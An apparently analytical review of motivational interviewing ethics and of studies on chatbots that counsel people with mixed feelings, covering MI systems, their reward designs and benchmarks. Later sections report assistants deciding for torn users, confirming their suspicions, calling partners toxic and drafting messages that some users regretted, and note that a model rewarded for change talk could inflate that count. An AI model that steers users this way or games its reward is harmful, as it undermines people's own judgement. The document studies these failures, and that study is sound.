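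It is debatable whether the counsellor's one-sided summary in the weeknight conversation subverted the parent's judgement. The counsellor hid no facts, since everything the summary left out had come from the parent a few minutes earlier. But the parent committed to a plan straight after hearing a list of reasons for it and none against.

If the counsellor insulted the parent, it was by managing their attention instead of reasoning with them openly. The insult is milder because the parent wanted help cutting down. The counsellor could have removed most of the doubt by saying, "I'll mostly ask about your reasons for drinking less", and by asking about the bad days before accepting the plan.

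The same technique would fit Wilkinson's definition much better if a counsellor used it on the person undecided about having a child. That person has not asked for help wanting a child, and the reasons the counsellor left out might be the ones that should decide the matter.

Miller and Rollnick, the founders of motivational interviewing (MI), write that it cannot manufacture a motivation the client lacks, and that it cannot work unless the change is in some way consistent with the client's own goals or values. If so, a counsellor who steered clients against their values would fail. Black and Forsberg call this a very undemanding standard. An ambivalent person has goals and values on both sides, so a change in either direction will be consistent with some of them. If someone is undecided about having a child, a counsellor could steer them towards it by evoking their wish to raise a child,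 or away from it by evoking their love of quiet, and the motives would be genuine either way.

It is also uncertain whether MI works only when a change fits what people deeply value. Black and Helgason (2018), in *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care*, consider the argument that it must, because even skilled counsellors often fail to change people. They agree that this gives the claim some support, but point out that a method can fail to change some people and still manipulate others. To test the claim, researchers would need to know what clients valued before the conversation. A trial could record those values, randomly assign clients to evocation or a decisional balance, and compare how well their later choices matched the values recorded.

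The founders' other reply is that nobody can take a person's autonomy away. In the question-and-answer session, Miller calls patient autonomy "a fact", and in the 2009 article he and Rollnick write that even prisoners in concentration camps kept the choice of how to be. The client does have the last word, but that doesn't rule out manipulation. Someone who signs a contract after a swindler lies to them also has the last word, and the swindler has still wronged them. If having the last word were enough protection, MI would be harmless in sales too, and the founders would have no reason to ban it there.

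Rollnick's own answer in that session is more persuasive. When a questioner suggests that counsellors often disguise advice as drawing out change talk, he replies that the tension is real. He describes a woman who is addicted to heroin, makes a living through prostitution and loves her daughter. He would first work hard to gain her trust, then ask permission to advise her, stress that the choice is hers and listen to what she thinks of the advice. Such advice is easier to defend than selective listening, because she can recognise it as advice and argue with it.

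Miller answers the same question by saying that the goals are no secret when someone walks into a smoking clinic. This defends the goal well, but the smoker may still not know that the counsellor will develop their reasons for quitting and let their reasons for smoking drop.

In the third reply, Black and Forsberg themselves point out that the realistic alternatives to MI are the usual treatment, each practitioner's own discretion or doing nothing, and that any of these could be worse. A hurried doctor who lectures patients may respect them less than a counsellor who steers them gently. On this reply, MI may sometimes be manipulative but its benefits can justify it, so the justification has to be argued case by case.

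### From drunk driving to parenthood

Whether a counsellor may steer a client seems to depend mainly on who bears the harm and how much the benefit varies with the client's values. Neutrality can be wrong when other people bear the harm. For example, a counsellor who carefully explored the advantages of driving home drunk would be treating the danger to strangers as one consideration among many.

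Black and Forsberg argue similarly about clients with HIV who might infect a sexual partner or someone who shares their needles. They think it is always permissible to steer such a client towards telling the other person about the infection, even if the client ends up worse off, because a decisional balance would make silence look like a legitimate option. The argument depends on a real risk of infection. Someone whose treatment keeps the virus undetectable does not pass it on through sex, so the case for steering them towards telling a sexual partner is much weaker.

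Steering can also be acceptable when nearly everyone would benefit. Black and Forsberg's example is pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), medication that people without HIV take to lower their risk of infection. PrEP helps most people who take it and slows the spread of the virus, so Black and Forsberg consider a small risk of manipulation acceptable. But they add that whether counsellors should promote it depends partly on the area's public education and access to sexual health services. As more people take PrEP, others may feel protected and use condoms less, and PrEP doesn't prevent other sexually transmitted infections.

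For people who already have HIV, the change a counsellor should encourage can reverse. Taking the medication regularly is clearly good for them, but taking it irregularly can produce drug-resistant virus. If a client firmly refuses to take it regularly, Black and Forsberg think it may be better to help them decide whether to take it at all, or even to steer them towards stopping for a while. The counsellor would still be aiming for less illness, but the opposite statements would now count as change talk.

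*Would it be ethical to use motivational interviewing to increase family consent* (Black and Forsberg, 2014) considers conversations with relatives about donating the organs of someone who has died. Black and Forsberg expect that motivational interviewing could raise consent rates modestly, and they cannot guarantee that it would never be manipulative. They still conclude that it would be permissible, and propose trials in countries where the public widely supports donation. Such support makes it more likely that a family's reasons for agreeing are their own.

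MI's founders require the change to be in the client's own interest, but here the people who benefit are strangers on a waiting list. The founders' ban on using MI to recruit research participants, who also mostly help strangers, seems to cover grieving relatives too. Anyone who accepts Black and Forsberg's conclusion has to reject that rule or make an exception when lives are at stake.

A living donor, by contrast, undergoes surgery for someone else's benefit. In *Research on MI in Equipoise*, Zuckoff and Dew discuss using MI with potential donors without favouring donation or refusal. They note that donors who are still ambivalent before surgery tend to have worse physical outcomes. Resolving the ambivalence could therefore help the donor whichever way they decide, but a counsellor who pressed for donation might only silence the doubts.

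It is harder to say whether a counsellor may choose the direction in conversations about dying. Some terminally ill patients are torn over whether to tell their families how little time they have. They may want support and a family that is prepared, but also want to keep hope alive or spare people distress. Black and Helgason cite a Swedish study of 691 widowers in which those less prepared for their wife's death had more anxiety and sleep problems four to five years later. Another Swedish study, of 379 widows, linked less than a day's awareness of the coming death to anxiety years later. These are associations, and families that talk openly may cope better for other reasons, but they give counsellors a motive to steer patients towards talking.

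Kathryn Pollak and colleagues argued that MI cannot be directive in palliative care because there is no objectively correct answer about what makes a good death. Black and Helgason reply that counsellors obviously can steer these patients, and that the question is whether they should. They also think some deaths are plainly bad for the patient, such as one prolonged at any cost. But they largely agree with Pollak about telling the family. A patient estranged from their relatives may have good reason to stay silent, and the usual view in medical ethics is that the patient's interests come first, so neutrality is the better starting point.

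Black and Helgason nevertheless conclude that steering may be permissible, because staying neutral is harder and mistakes in attempting it are more serious. Many practitioners take years to become proficient even at ordinary MI. A counsellor who promised neutrality and then steered by accident would violate the patient's autonomy, so it may be better to steer openly, explaining the aim and methods and asking for consent.

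The requirement to be open is sound, but the rest of the argument is weaker. If counsellors can't be trusted to stay neutral, they could use a written list of questions that covers both sides, or leave the subject to someone with more training. Counsellors who steer badly can also do serious harm, since a patient can't take the news back once the family has heard it. Black and Helgason themselves are not certain that consent would make manipulation acceptable.

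The case for neutrality is stronger when a wrong choice could endanger the client and only the client knows enough to judge. Black and Forsberg favour a decisional balance when a client is considering telling relatives about their HIV and nobody is at risk of infection, because disclosure can lead to rejection, violence or death. Miller would ordinarily stay neutral on whether someone should leave a violent partner, though he puts safety first and admits to a strong urge to shout "Get out!!" Helping the person stay safe doesn't have to involve deciding for them whether to leave.

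Whether to have a child belongs at the same end of the range, since either choice can lead to a good life and no professional knowledge can settle which one this person would prefer. The parent's evening wine falls somewhere in the middle. Steering is fairly easy to defend because the parent chose the target, but it would be harder if the parent had come about back pain and the counsellor had decided the real problem was alcohol.

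### Motivational interviewing on a suicide helpline

If counsellors have a duty to give anyone direction, they have it to people who contact a suicide prevention service in a crisis. These people are unlikely to be misled about the service's aim. Many are also ambivalent, with reasons for living as well as for dying, so MI seems well suited to the work.

Janssen, van Raak and colleagues (2022), in *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, tested this at 113 Suicide Prevention in the Netherlands. Counsellors first used the helpline's usual five-phase method: building rapport, clarifying the visitor's story, setting a goal, working it out and closing. They then had about seven hours of MI workshops, with optional coaching afterwards, and used MI in later chats. The study included 756 visitors and 55 counsellors. Visitors rated their urge to kill themselves and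 eight related feelings and beliefs on seven-point scales before and after the chat.

With the usual method, the urge fell by about 1.5 points. The change with MI differed by only 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.30, and the other eight measures showed no significant difference either. The interval is narrow enough to rule out a large immediate benefit from this version of MI. But the researchers did not assign visitors at random, the two sets of chats took place in different seasons, and only a small share of the helpline's visitors completed both questionnaires. There was also no follow-up, so the study could not detect any effect on whether people later sought help.

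About 93% of the counsellors' responses were consistent with MI, but they drew out little change talk. It made up only 40% of what visitors said for or against change, according to the results table (the discussion gives 48%). The benchmark, from research on drinking, was 78%. Janssen and colleagues suggest that without more change talk, MI and the usual method were largely the same. They blame short training and the slowness of typed chat, but also doubt that the benchmark suits people in an emergency.

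Part of the difficulty is that the target determines how a counsellor classifies what a visitor says. A description of unbearable pain is sustain talk if the target is staying alive, but it may count as change talk if the target is seeking help, because the pain is a reason to see someone. A counsellor who chose staying alive as the target and followed the method closely would say little about the pain, although it may be what the visitor most needs someone to understand.

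Withers's distinction is useful here because a counsellor can firmly favour the visitor staying alive and still ask at length why they want to die. Janssen and colleagues recommend keeping the opening of the chat short, since visitors voice so much sustain talk there, though not at the cost of a good working relationship. Their results don't support that advice, because they never compared shorter openings with longer ones. In an earlier trial with 132 veterans who had suicidal thoughts, those who received one or two sessions of MI were 41% less likely to report such thoughts six months later, but the difference was not statistically significant, so this trial doesn't settle the matter either.

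## AI systems that conduct motivational interviews

Developers of AI systems that conduct motivational interviews usually choose the target behaviour before the first user arrives. *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (2026) describes a coaching chatbot called Aimi and a test of it with physical activity as the target. Aimi's developers write a document that describes the target behaviour, the intended users and any relevant guidelines, and every conversation follows it. A similar document could cover drinking on weeknights. For the person undecided about having a child, the developers would have to choose one of the two options as the target, and the system would then work towards it with every user.

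Once a target is set, the system assesses the user's position on it at each turn, chooses a conversational move, words the reply and checks how the user responds. Developers can have a language model do all four tasks with a single prompt or split them into separate steps.

### Recognising mixed feelings

*Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (Bak, Quan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 evaluation in which chat models understood what users were asking for but struggled to recognise the motivation of people who were ambivalent or had no clear goal. The models often gave these people generic or directive replies. Developers have since replaced those models several times, and newer work tests narrower kinds of detection.

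One approach is to label each statement the user makes. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) presents MIBot, a chatbot for smokers, and a second program that analyses its transcripts. This program uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to split messages into single statements and label each of the user's statements as change talk, sustain talk or neutral, with the five previous turns as context. Two clinicians and two other team members also labelled ten transcripts. Agreement on the users' statements was 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is good enough to estimate a session's share of change talk, but the program could still easily mislabel a single remark.

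People also show mixed feelings in their voice, face and posture. González-González, Belharbi and colleagues (2025), in *BAH Dataset for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Digital Behavioural Change*, asked 300 people across Canada to film themselves answering up to seven questions. One question was about something they enjoyed but wished they would stop, or something they didn't do but wished they did. Three trained annotators then marked every stretch that showed ambivalence or hesitancy. They found some in 778 of the 1,427 videos. It usually came in bursts of about four seconds, which together made up 17% of the footage. In a check on a few videos, the annotators agreed fairly well on whether a video contained any (0.65 on the same scale) but less well on which moments showed it (0.41).

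Gu, Luo and Guo (2026), in *Multimodal Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition with Bidirectional Audio–Text Cross-Attention*, trained a program on the speech and transcripts from this dataset. It classified 72% of 525 test videos correctly. Their figures imply that 318 of those videos contained ambivalence or hesitancy, so a program that called every video ambivalent would have scored 61%. The trained program found 258 of the 318 but also flagged 86 of the 207 videos that contained none. An app with that many false alarms could easily treat a parent who has decided to keep the evening drink as still torn.

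The annotators used one label for both ambivalence and hesitancy because the two look alike. A program that learns from this label can't distinguish someone who wants two incompatible things from someone who is slow to start. The label also doesn't record what the person is torn between. Gu and colleagues suggest that an app could respond with encouragement suited to the user, but the app would first need to know what to encourage.

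### Choosing a move and wording the reply

MIBot relies mainly on one long prompt. Engineers and clinicians tested early versions on a simulated smoker and on colleagues pretending to be smokers, and rewrote the prompt whenever something went wrong, such as the chatbot talking too much or bringing up smoking before building rapport. The final prompt tells the chatbot to put off planning until the user voices less sustain talk, so the model has to judge the user's responses during the conversation. Other copies of GPT-4o monitor the conversation. One checks whether a reply might do harm, such as by suggesting a cigarette, and if so the chatbot writes a new reply.

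Bak and colleagues built CounselLLM, a diet counsellor, by giving an open model a description of its role and examples from human MI sessions. Because language models tend to be agreeable, they included an instruction in the description to encourage users to think about the harm unhealthy habits may do. In the paper's sample exchange, a user wants better breakfasts but struggles to find time and recipes. The counsellor praises the user's motivation and asks what small step would help in the morning. MI counsellors would normally find out why breakfast matters before asking about steps. Bak and colleagues note that language models often push ambivalent people towards action too early.

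Aimi produces each reply through a chain of small requests to a language model, Meta's Llama 3.3. The conversation starts with the task of engaging. In one request, the model checks whether the conversation has met the goals of its current task, and if it has, Aimi moves on to focusing, evoking or planning. In the next, the model picks techniques that suit the task and plans the reply, and in another it writes the reply. Models working from a single prompt tend to drift in long conversations, and Aimi's developers expect the narrower requests to prevent that.

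Aimi uses a further request to check whether the user has gone off topic. If someone mentions stress at work during a session on exercise, Aimi briefly acknowledges it and gently steers them back to the subject. But in a session on drinking, stress at work might be the parent's main reason for opening the wine. If Aimi classed it as a digression, it would pass over the same kind of remark as the counsellor did in the weeknight conversation.

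*Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (Zeng and Nakano, 2025) describes a system that keeps a running record of the user's goals, problems, experiences and plans. At each turn, the system looks up similar moments in five human MI sessions and uses the counsellors' moves as examples for choosing its own. The record of a problem has fields for the harm the problem does and for how much the user needs to improve. To support a decisional balance, the record would also need a field for what the user likes about the habit.

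### Training models on MI

Developers can also fine-tune a model for MI. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to rewrite ordinary Chinese counselling conversations in the style of MI, then trained three open models on 2,000 of the rewritten conversations. The models' overall MITI ratings came close to those of human MI sessions, but the models made fewer complex reflections.

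Training by imitation gives a model only one reply to each client remark, although a counsellor could respond well in several ways. Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *MIThinker*, therefore added reinforcement learning, in which a model produces varied outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. MIThinker is a small model that writes a private note, which they call a thought, before each reply. The note describes the client's state of mind and the best next move. A larger model reads it and writes the reply to the client.

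Counsellors don't record their thoughts during sessions, so Yang and colleagues had a language model infer what they might have been thinking before each reply. They used 110 good sessions from a collection of staged MI demonstrations. They kept a thought if it helped GPT-4o produce a reply closer to the counsellor's actual one than it produced without the thought. Otherwise the model revised the thought, up to five times. This gave them about 31,000 thoughts.

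MIThinker first learned to imitate these thoughts and then trained against a reward with three parts:

- **Format** earns 1 point if the thought covers everything it should, and 0 otherwise.
- **Alignment** earns up to 1 point for matching the reconstructed thought on six items: the client's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and trust, and the counsellor's next move.
- **Reasonableness** earns up to 1 point from a separate model trained on people's general preferences about reasoning.

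A thought earns 2.37 out of 3 if it is in the right format (1 point), matches four of the six items (0.67) and gets 0.70 for reasonableness.

This reward encourages MIThinker to resemble the counsellors in the demonstrations. It doesn't depend on what the client says next, or on whether the client reaches a decision they can live with. The label for the next move also doesn't show whether the move leans towards or away from change, so a complex reflection of why the parent enjoys wine has the same label as one of why they want to stop. Any tendency to favour change has to come from the reconstructed thoughts, and it probably does, because they come from good MI demonstrations. When experts checked 60 of these thoughts, they judged between 71% and 79% of the readings of the client's state of mind to be accurate, so MIThinker is sometimes rewarded for repeating a mistake.

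Yang and colleagues tested MIThinker on 190 simulated clients played by GPT-4o. With its help, a GPT-4o counsellor evoked motivation to change in 46.8% of sessions, compared with 31.5% when the counsellor had only a basic prompt. An older system called CAMI, which has separate modules for reading the client and exploring topics, did so in 53.1% but took 33 seconds per turn instead of five. Real clients may be harder to motivate, since Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, note that simulated clients in earlier studies were overly compliant.

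GPT-4o, acting as the rater, gave the version of MIThinker described above 3.14 for cultivating change talk and 3.07 for softening sustain talk, while human counsellors in good sessions got 3.95 and 3.88. These figures don't support Yang and colleagues' description of MIThinker's MITI ratings as comparable to those of the counsellors.

A developer could instead reward change talk directly, since programs like the one Ali and colleagues built can count it. A model trained this way would learn whatever raises the count. In the weeknight conversation, a counsellor who answered every statement by asking for another reason to cut down might have raised the parent's share of change talk from 0.67 to nearly 1 without changing what the parent wanted. The amount of change talk didn't predict later behaviour in Magill and colleagues' pooled studies, so a model could keep scoring higher without helping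 anyone drink less. Rewarding later behaviour would avoid that problem, but developers would have to wait weeks or months to score each conversation, and they would still have to choose which behaviour to reward.

### Scoring the models as counsellors

Jha and colleagues, at a psychiatric hospital in Bengaluru, applied the full MITI to ten models, three proprietary and seven open. They used two sets of transcripts. The first had 96 sessions about alcohol or tobacco, which they wrote from training videos and remembered clients. An addiction psychiatrist then rewrote the counsellor's lines to make them as good as possible. The second came from recordings of 34 sessions that a psychiatrist held with 30 patients. For both sets, the models wrote their own versions of the counsellor's lines.

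On the written transcripts, all ten models had good scores for everything except the ratio of reflections to questions, where only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 reached the good range. No model confronted clients or broke the method's other rules. Jha and colleagues regard statements that affirm clients, stress their autonomy or invite collaboration as the spirit of MI. The psychiatrist made the most such statements, and most models made few.

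Grok 3 and those two models went on to the clinical transcripts, where they outscored the psychiatrist who had conducted the sessions.

| In the 34 clinical sessions | Psychiatrist | The three models |
|---|---|---|
| Complex reflections, as a share of all reflections | 39% | 96% or more |
| Reflections per question | 1.2 | 2.8 to 8.7 |
| Median words per reply | 7 | 27 to 46 |

Even in a combined ranking that penalised long replies, Gemini came first in 26 of the 34 sessions and the psychiatrist in seven. But part of this advantage may come from the scoring. A clinician who says "yeah" at the right moment may help a client more than one who offers a complex reflection, but only the reflection earns credit. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be a measurement artefact. The psychiatrist was also working live, while the models had no client waiting. One of the two coders of the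 written transcripts was the psychiatrist who had written the human lines, so hiding who wrote each version can't have fully blinded her.

A more serious flaw is that the client's replies were fixed in advance. At each turn, the model received the original conversation up to that point, with the human counsellor's replies instead of its own. In one clinical session, a patient said that his father used to drink his alcohol straight. The psychiatrist asked, "No dilution?" and the patient confirmed it. Gemini instead remarked that the experience had drawn a clear line for the patient about drinking. The patient's next reply still answers the psychiatrist's question, even though Gemini's version doesn't include it.

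The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can write a good next line in a conversation that a human counsellor has kept on course. It can't show whether a patient would have said more after Gemini's reflection or grown tired of 45-word replies. It also can't detect mistakes that build up, because each turn starts from the human counsellor's version of the conversation. Jha and colleagues cite a study by Oster and colleagues in which GPT-4o did less well in live 45-minute conversations with human actors. Its MITI scores were 2.5 for technique and 2.7 for the relationship, both below fair. Oster's team used a simpler prompt, so the live format may not explain the whole difference.

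Jha and colleagues also asked two other psychiatrists to guess whether a human or a model had written the counsellor's lines. They were right 56% of the time, though they knew that models had written two thirds of the transcripts and could have scored 67% by always answering "AI". They answered "AI" for 51% of the human transcripts, 57% of Gemini's and 60% of Gemma's, so they could barely tell the humans from the models. However, the test used only the written transcripts, in which the human replies had a median length of about 20 words. The models might have been much easier to spot next to the seven-word replies of the live sessions.

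*Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing* (Teferra, Huang and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, March 2026) used a similar design. At each of 3,706 therapist turns in 154 MI sessions available online, the researchers gave GPT-4o mini the conversation so far and compared its reply with the therapist's. Similarity in meaning averaged 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect match. An automated judge rated the model's replies 0.72 out of 1 for how well they suited the context. The model's replies were much longer than the therapists'. Where they differed most, the model tended to offer empathy and reflection while the therapist clarified something or closed the session.

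The low similarity is hard to interpret because two good therapists might also answer the same remark differently, and the study had no second therapist for comparison. How closely a reply resembled the therapist's was also unrelated to how appropriate the judge found it (a correlation of −0.01). Venkat Bhat, one of the researchers, told the University of Toronto that "sounds supportive" is not the same as "safe and effective therapy".

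Aimi's developers had 18 adults each hold live typed sessions with Aimi, a scripted chatbot and a human coach who had taken a 10-hour online course and a two-day refresher. An expert coded the transcripts. The median share of change talk was 91% with Aimi, 73% with the human and 67% with the scripted chatbot. Aimi and the human coach both received an overall rating of 4 out of 7, which is average competence.

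The 91% figure is weak evidence about ambivalence because the participants were pretending to be inactive. Twelve of the 18 already met the guidelines for physical activity. Someone playing an inactive person has no sedentary habit to give up, and may produce change talk just to continue the role-play. In addition, the human coach used for comparison was a beginner, and only one expert coded the sessions.

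### Satisfaction, readiness and behaviour

Despite Aimi's high fidelity to MI, participants' ratings of the three coaches did not differ significantly. Several people complained that Aimi kept repeating what they had said, and others wanted suggestions rather than questions. Even when one participant asked for a suggestion, Aimi responded with a question. A skilled MI counsellor could have given some advice at that point.

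Zeng and Nakano found a sharper conflict between following the method and pleasing users. They randomly assigned 192 people to different versions of their system, all running on GPT-4o. Half discussed their diet and the other half discussed anything they wanted to change. The study mainly compared the full system, with its running record, to a simpler version that had only a prompt with five sample dialogues. Zeng and Nakano counted each user's change talk and how much of it came in response to advice. They made the same count in sessions with human counsellors.

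| Change talk | Simple prompt | Full system | Human counsellors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements per session, diet | 2.0 | 4.0 | 21.7 |
| Statements per session, any topic | 3.9 | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Share prompted by advice, diet | 79% | 3% | 1% |
| Share prompted by advice, any topic | 83% | 1% | 1% |

Questions designed to draw out change talk made up about 18% of the full system's sentences and 1% of the simple version's. Yet across both topics, users of the full system voiced only about a third more change talk than users of the simple version, and the gain came entirely from the conversations about diet. Part of the gap between the systems and human counsellors arose because the human sessions were spoken and the others were typed.

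Users felt most motivated after talking to the simple version, which gave them advice. In the trial by Catley and colleagues, smokers also became more motivated after health education than after MI. Zeng and Nakano see their own result as a sign of over-reliance on AI and argue that their system is better for users because it makes them think for themselves. That may be true, but some users who ask for advice may have done their thinking already. The study also ended with a questionnaire on the same day, so it can't show which group went on to eat differently.

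Ali and colleagues followed people for longer. They recruited 106 smokers online, most of them with little confidence that they could quit, and had them chat by text with MIBot for about 20 minutes. Participants rated their confidence, the importance of quitting and their readiness to quit from 0 to 10 before the conversation, right after it and a week later. Average confidence rose from 2.8 to 4.6 and was still 4.5 after a week. Importance rose from 5.7 to 6.1 over the week. Readiness went from 5.2 to 5.5, not a significant change.

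The study had no control group, which matters more than usual because the researchers picked people mainly for low confidence, and people picked for a low score tend to score higher next time even if nothing has happened. Participants were also paid and knew what the chatbot was for, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Part of the rise in confidence could still be real. But confidence concerns whether people think they can quit, and a smoker who feels more able to quit may be just as torn about wanting to. Ratings of importance and readiness, which are closer to wanting, changed much less.

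MIBot did well on the other measures. Ali and colleagues' program classed 98% of MIBot's statements as consistent with MI, and 59% of what smokers said for or against quitting was change talk. Almost all participants (92%) enjoyed the conversation, but only 66% found it helpful. They rated MIBot's empathy at 42 out of 50, compared with an average of 46 for nurses in an earlier study.

CounselLLM's results were similar. After using it, people stated a stronger intention to change their diet straight away, though this doesn't show that they went on to eat better. Their knowledge and perceptions stayed the same.

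Much of the older research measures only how users feel about a system. Jha and colleagues describe a review of 15 studies of AI-delivered MI. All 15 reported that the systems were feasible and acceptable, but only six checked whether the systems were practising MI. Users can enjoy a chatbot that counsels poorly, and even one with near-perfect MITI scores may not change their behaviour, as happened with human counsellors in several trials.

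To find out whether such systems change behaviour, researchers need large randomised trials. In Cochrane's review, human MI reduced substance use by 0.12 standard deviations in the medium term compared with no intervention. If a chatbot did equally well, a trial would need roughly 1,090 people per group (about 15.7/d², where d is the effect size) for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. The total, 2,180, is about 20 times as many people as tried MIBot. Ali and colleagues plan a randomised trial that compares one session of MIBot with a simpler digital programme. If the simpler programme also helps, the difference between the groups will be smaller, and the trial will need even more people.

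## How general assistants treat a torn user

A general assistant has no document that names a target behaviour. People ask it what a cold email from a boss means or how to word a message to an ex, and they may have mixed feelings about the answer. The model often detects only one side of the conflict and may not detect that there is a conflict.

Two failures are common. A model can resolve mixed feelings by deciding for users, telling them what a situation means or what to do about it. It can also echo users, mirroring whatever they say now and agreeing with it. One reply can do both. If the person undecided about having a child writes late at night that they would probably be a bad parent, the reply "It sounds as if you already know your answer" agrees with them and decides for them.

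### Settling what the facts leave open

For *What Did They Mean?* (2026), Yuan, Han and colleagues wrote 24 prompts about ambiguous social situations, such as a date who laughed all evening but left without mentioning another meeting. In March 2025 they sent each prompt to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash. They counted a reply as preserving the uncertainty if it acknowledged that the question was open, did not settle on one reading and gave no advice that assumed one. Only nine of the 72 replies met all three criteria.

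The models settled on one interpretation in several ways. In 20 replies they expanded the user's suspicion into a fuller story, and in nine they replaced it with a different story told just as confidently. In 63 they recommended an action that assumed one interpretation was correct. They also used hedges such as "maybe" in 63 replies but still led the user to a single conclusion. They extended the user's story more often when the prompt was in the first person (13 of 36 replies) than when someone described the same kind of situation from outside (7 of 36).

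The pattern is clearer than the exact numbers. By the counts for each model, at least 69 replies showed some form of closure, which would leave at most three that preserved the uncertainty, not nine. One researcher did all the coding, and the standard was strict. When a user asked about a friend's unpaid debt, Gemini suggested a direct but gentle conversation. Yuan and colleagues cite this as advice that assumes one reading, though it would be sensible whether the friend had forgotten the debt or was avoiding it.

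These situations were also ambiguous rather than ambivalent, because the user lacked a fact about someone else's mind. But a confident guess about someone else can still influence the user's own decision. Suppose the undecided person asks why their partner went quiet after visiting friends with a new baby, and the model answers that he isn't ready. They may then count his supposed reluctance as a reason against having a child, although he may only have been tired.

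### Handing over the decision

The largest study of how this happens in ordinary use is by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*. Some of the team work at Anthropic, which develops Claude. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. In their framework, a conversation disempowers people if it moves them towards false beliefs, value judgements that are not truly theirs, or actions that don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each:

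- **Reality distortion potential** means that the model may give the user a false picture, for example by confirming a suspicion without good evidence.
- **Value judgement distortion potential** means that the user leaves moral questions to the model, such as whether they are a good person.
- **Action distortion potential** means that the user hands over choices that depend on their values, for example by sending a partner messages that the model wrote.

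Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). But moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health. Software development lowered the overall average because it made up about 40% of use and had a rate below 1%. The 8% figure is therefore more relevant than the average for someone asking about a partner or a child.

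Most of these users asked whether they were wrong, what to do or what to say, and they seldom objected to the answer. In some long conversations about relationships, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, without helping them work out what they valued. In others, it wrote complete messages and advised users when to send them. Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to someone else is not harmful in itself. A user who has already decided to end a relationship may just want help with the wording. The classifiers did not record whether users were torn, so the 8% probably includes many who were not.

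The evidence of regret comes closer to showing ambivalence. Signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. One group of about 50 cases involved people who had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had written or coached. Some wrote afterwards "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". That intuition may have been the side of an inner conflict that they and Claude didn't discuss. Some may instead have regretted the message because it was badly received, which also happens to people who write their own. The true rate is probably higher than 0.018%, since someone who regrets a message a month later has little reason to tell the chatbot.

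*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measures six model behaviours that the researchers expect to support people's control over their own lives. One test, "Defer Important Decisions", checks whether models hand important decisions back to the user. A simulated user asks the model to make a major life decision and says they will act on its answer. In early trials, models consistently handed the decision back, so the researchers had each simulated user argue that the model should choose, for example because the user was under too much stress.

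Each reply starts with 10 points, and a second model, OpenAI's o3, deducts points for each fault it finds from a list. The score is the average over 500 such requests, as a percentage of the 10 points. A model that lost all 10 points on half the requests and 2 points on the other half would score 40%.

The 25 models averaged 39.2%. Anthropic's models scored highest (59.5%), followed by Google's (42.5%), Meta's (30.3%), OpenAI's (26.1%) and xAI's (17.8%). Models from the same company could differ widely. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 48.8% and its GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%. The typical reply expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action, much like the hedged replies in Yuan and colleagues' study.

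A model can also steer users while declining to decide for them. In another of the benchmark's tests, simulated users had to choose between an unusual value, such as a strong attachment to palindromes, and a conventional benefit, such as money. Anthropic's models did worst there (25.1%), because they more often steered users towards the conventional benefit. Similarly, the person undecided about a child may value quiet more than most people do, and a model could treat that as a minor consideration even while telling them the choice is theirs.

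Asking a question first is often better than a verdict or a refusal. On a test of whether models ask for missing information, models averaged only 24.2%, but GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, then among the newest, scored between 62% and 81%. The requests in that test lacked facts the model needed, so the results don't show whether a model would ask about a motive the user had left out. All the tests also consist of a single message and reply, whereas many of the conversations that worried Sharma and colleagues ran to dozens of exchanges.

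### Acting on the advice

A chatbot's bad habit of deciding for users does more harm if they follow its advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with a representative sample of 2,302 people. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. The researchers gave the model eight sets of instructions, varying the emphasis on safety, how practical the advice should be and whether the model had personal details about the user. A control group talked to it about hobbies.

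Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the model's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group. Nobody had told the model to advise the control group, but it still made about two suggestions about hobbies for every five exchanges. Giving the model personal details raised the proportion who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Instructions about safety and practicality made no clear difference.

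People were not much more cautious when more was at stake. Automated graders rated each piece of advice by how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it would be to follow. More than 60% of people followed the advice even when the graders rated the stakes as high or very high, as did 62% of those whose problem was very severe. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have said yes to be polite.

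Advice on a personal issue did not make people feel better than a chat about hobbies did. On a well-being score combining several questionnaires, people who had discussed a personal issue scored slightly lower right after the conversation than those who had discussed hobbies, by 0.09 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). By the follow-up the gap was 0.02, and the interval included zero. People who followed the advice reported greater well-being than those who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. This link may only mean that people who are ready to change something both take advice and feel better.

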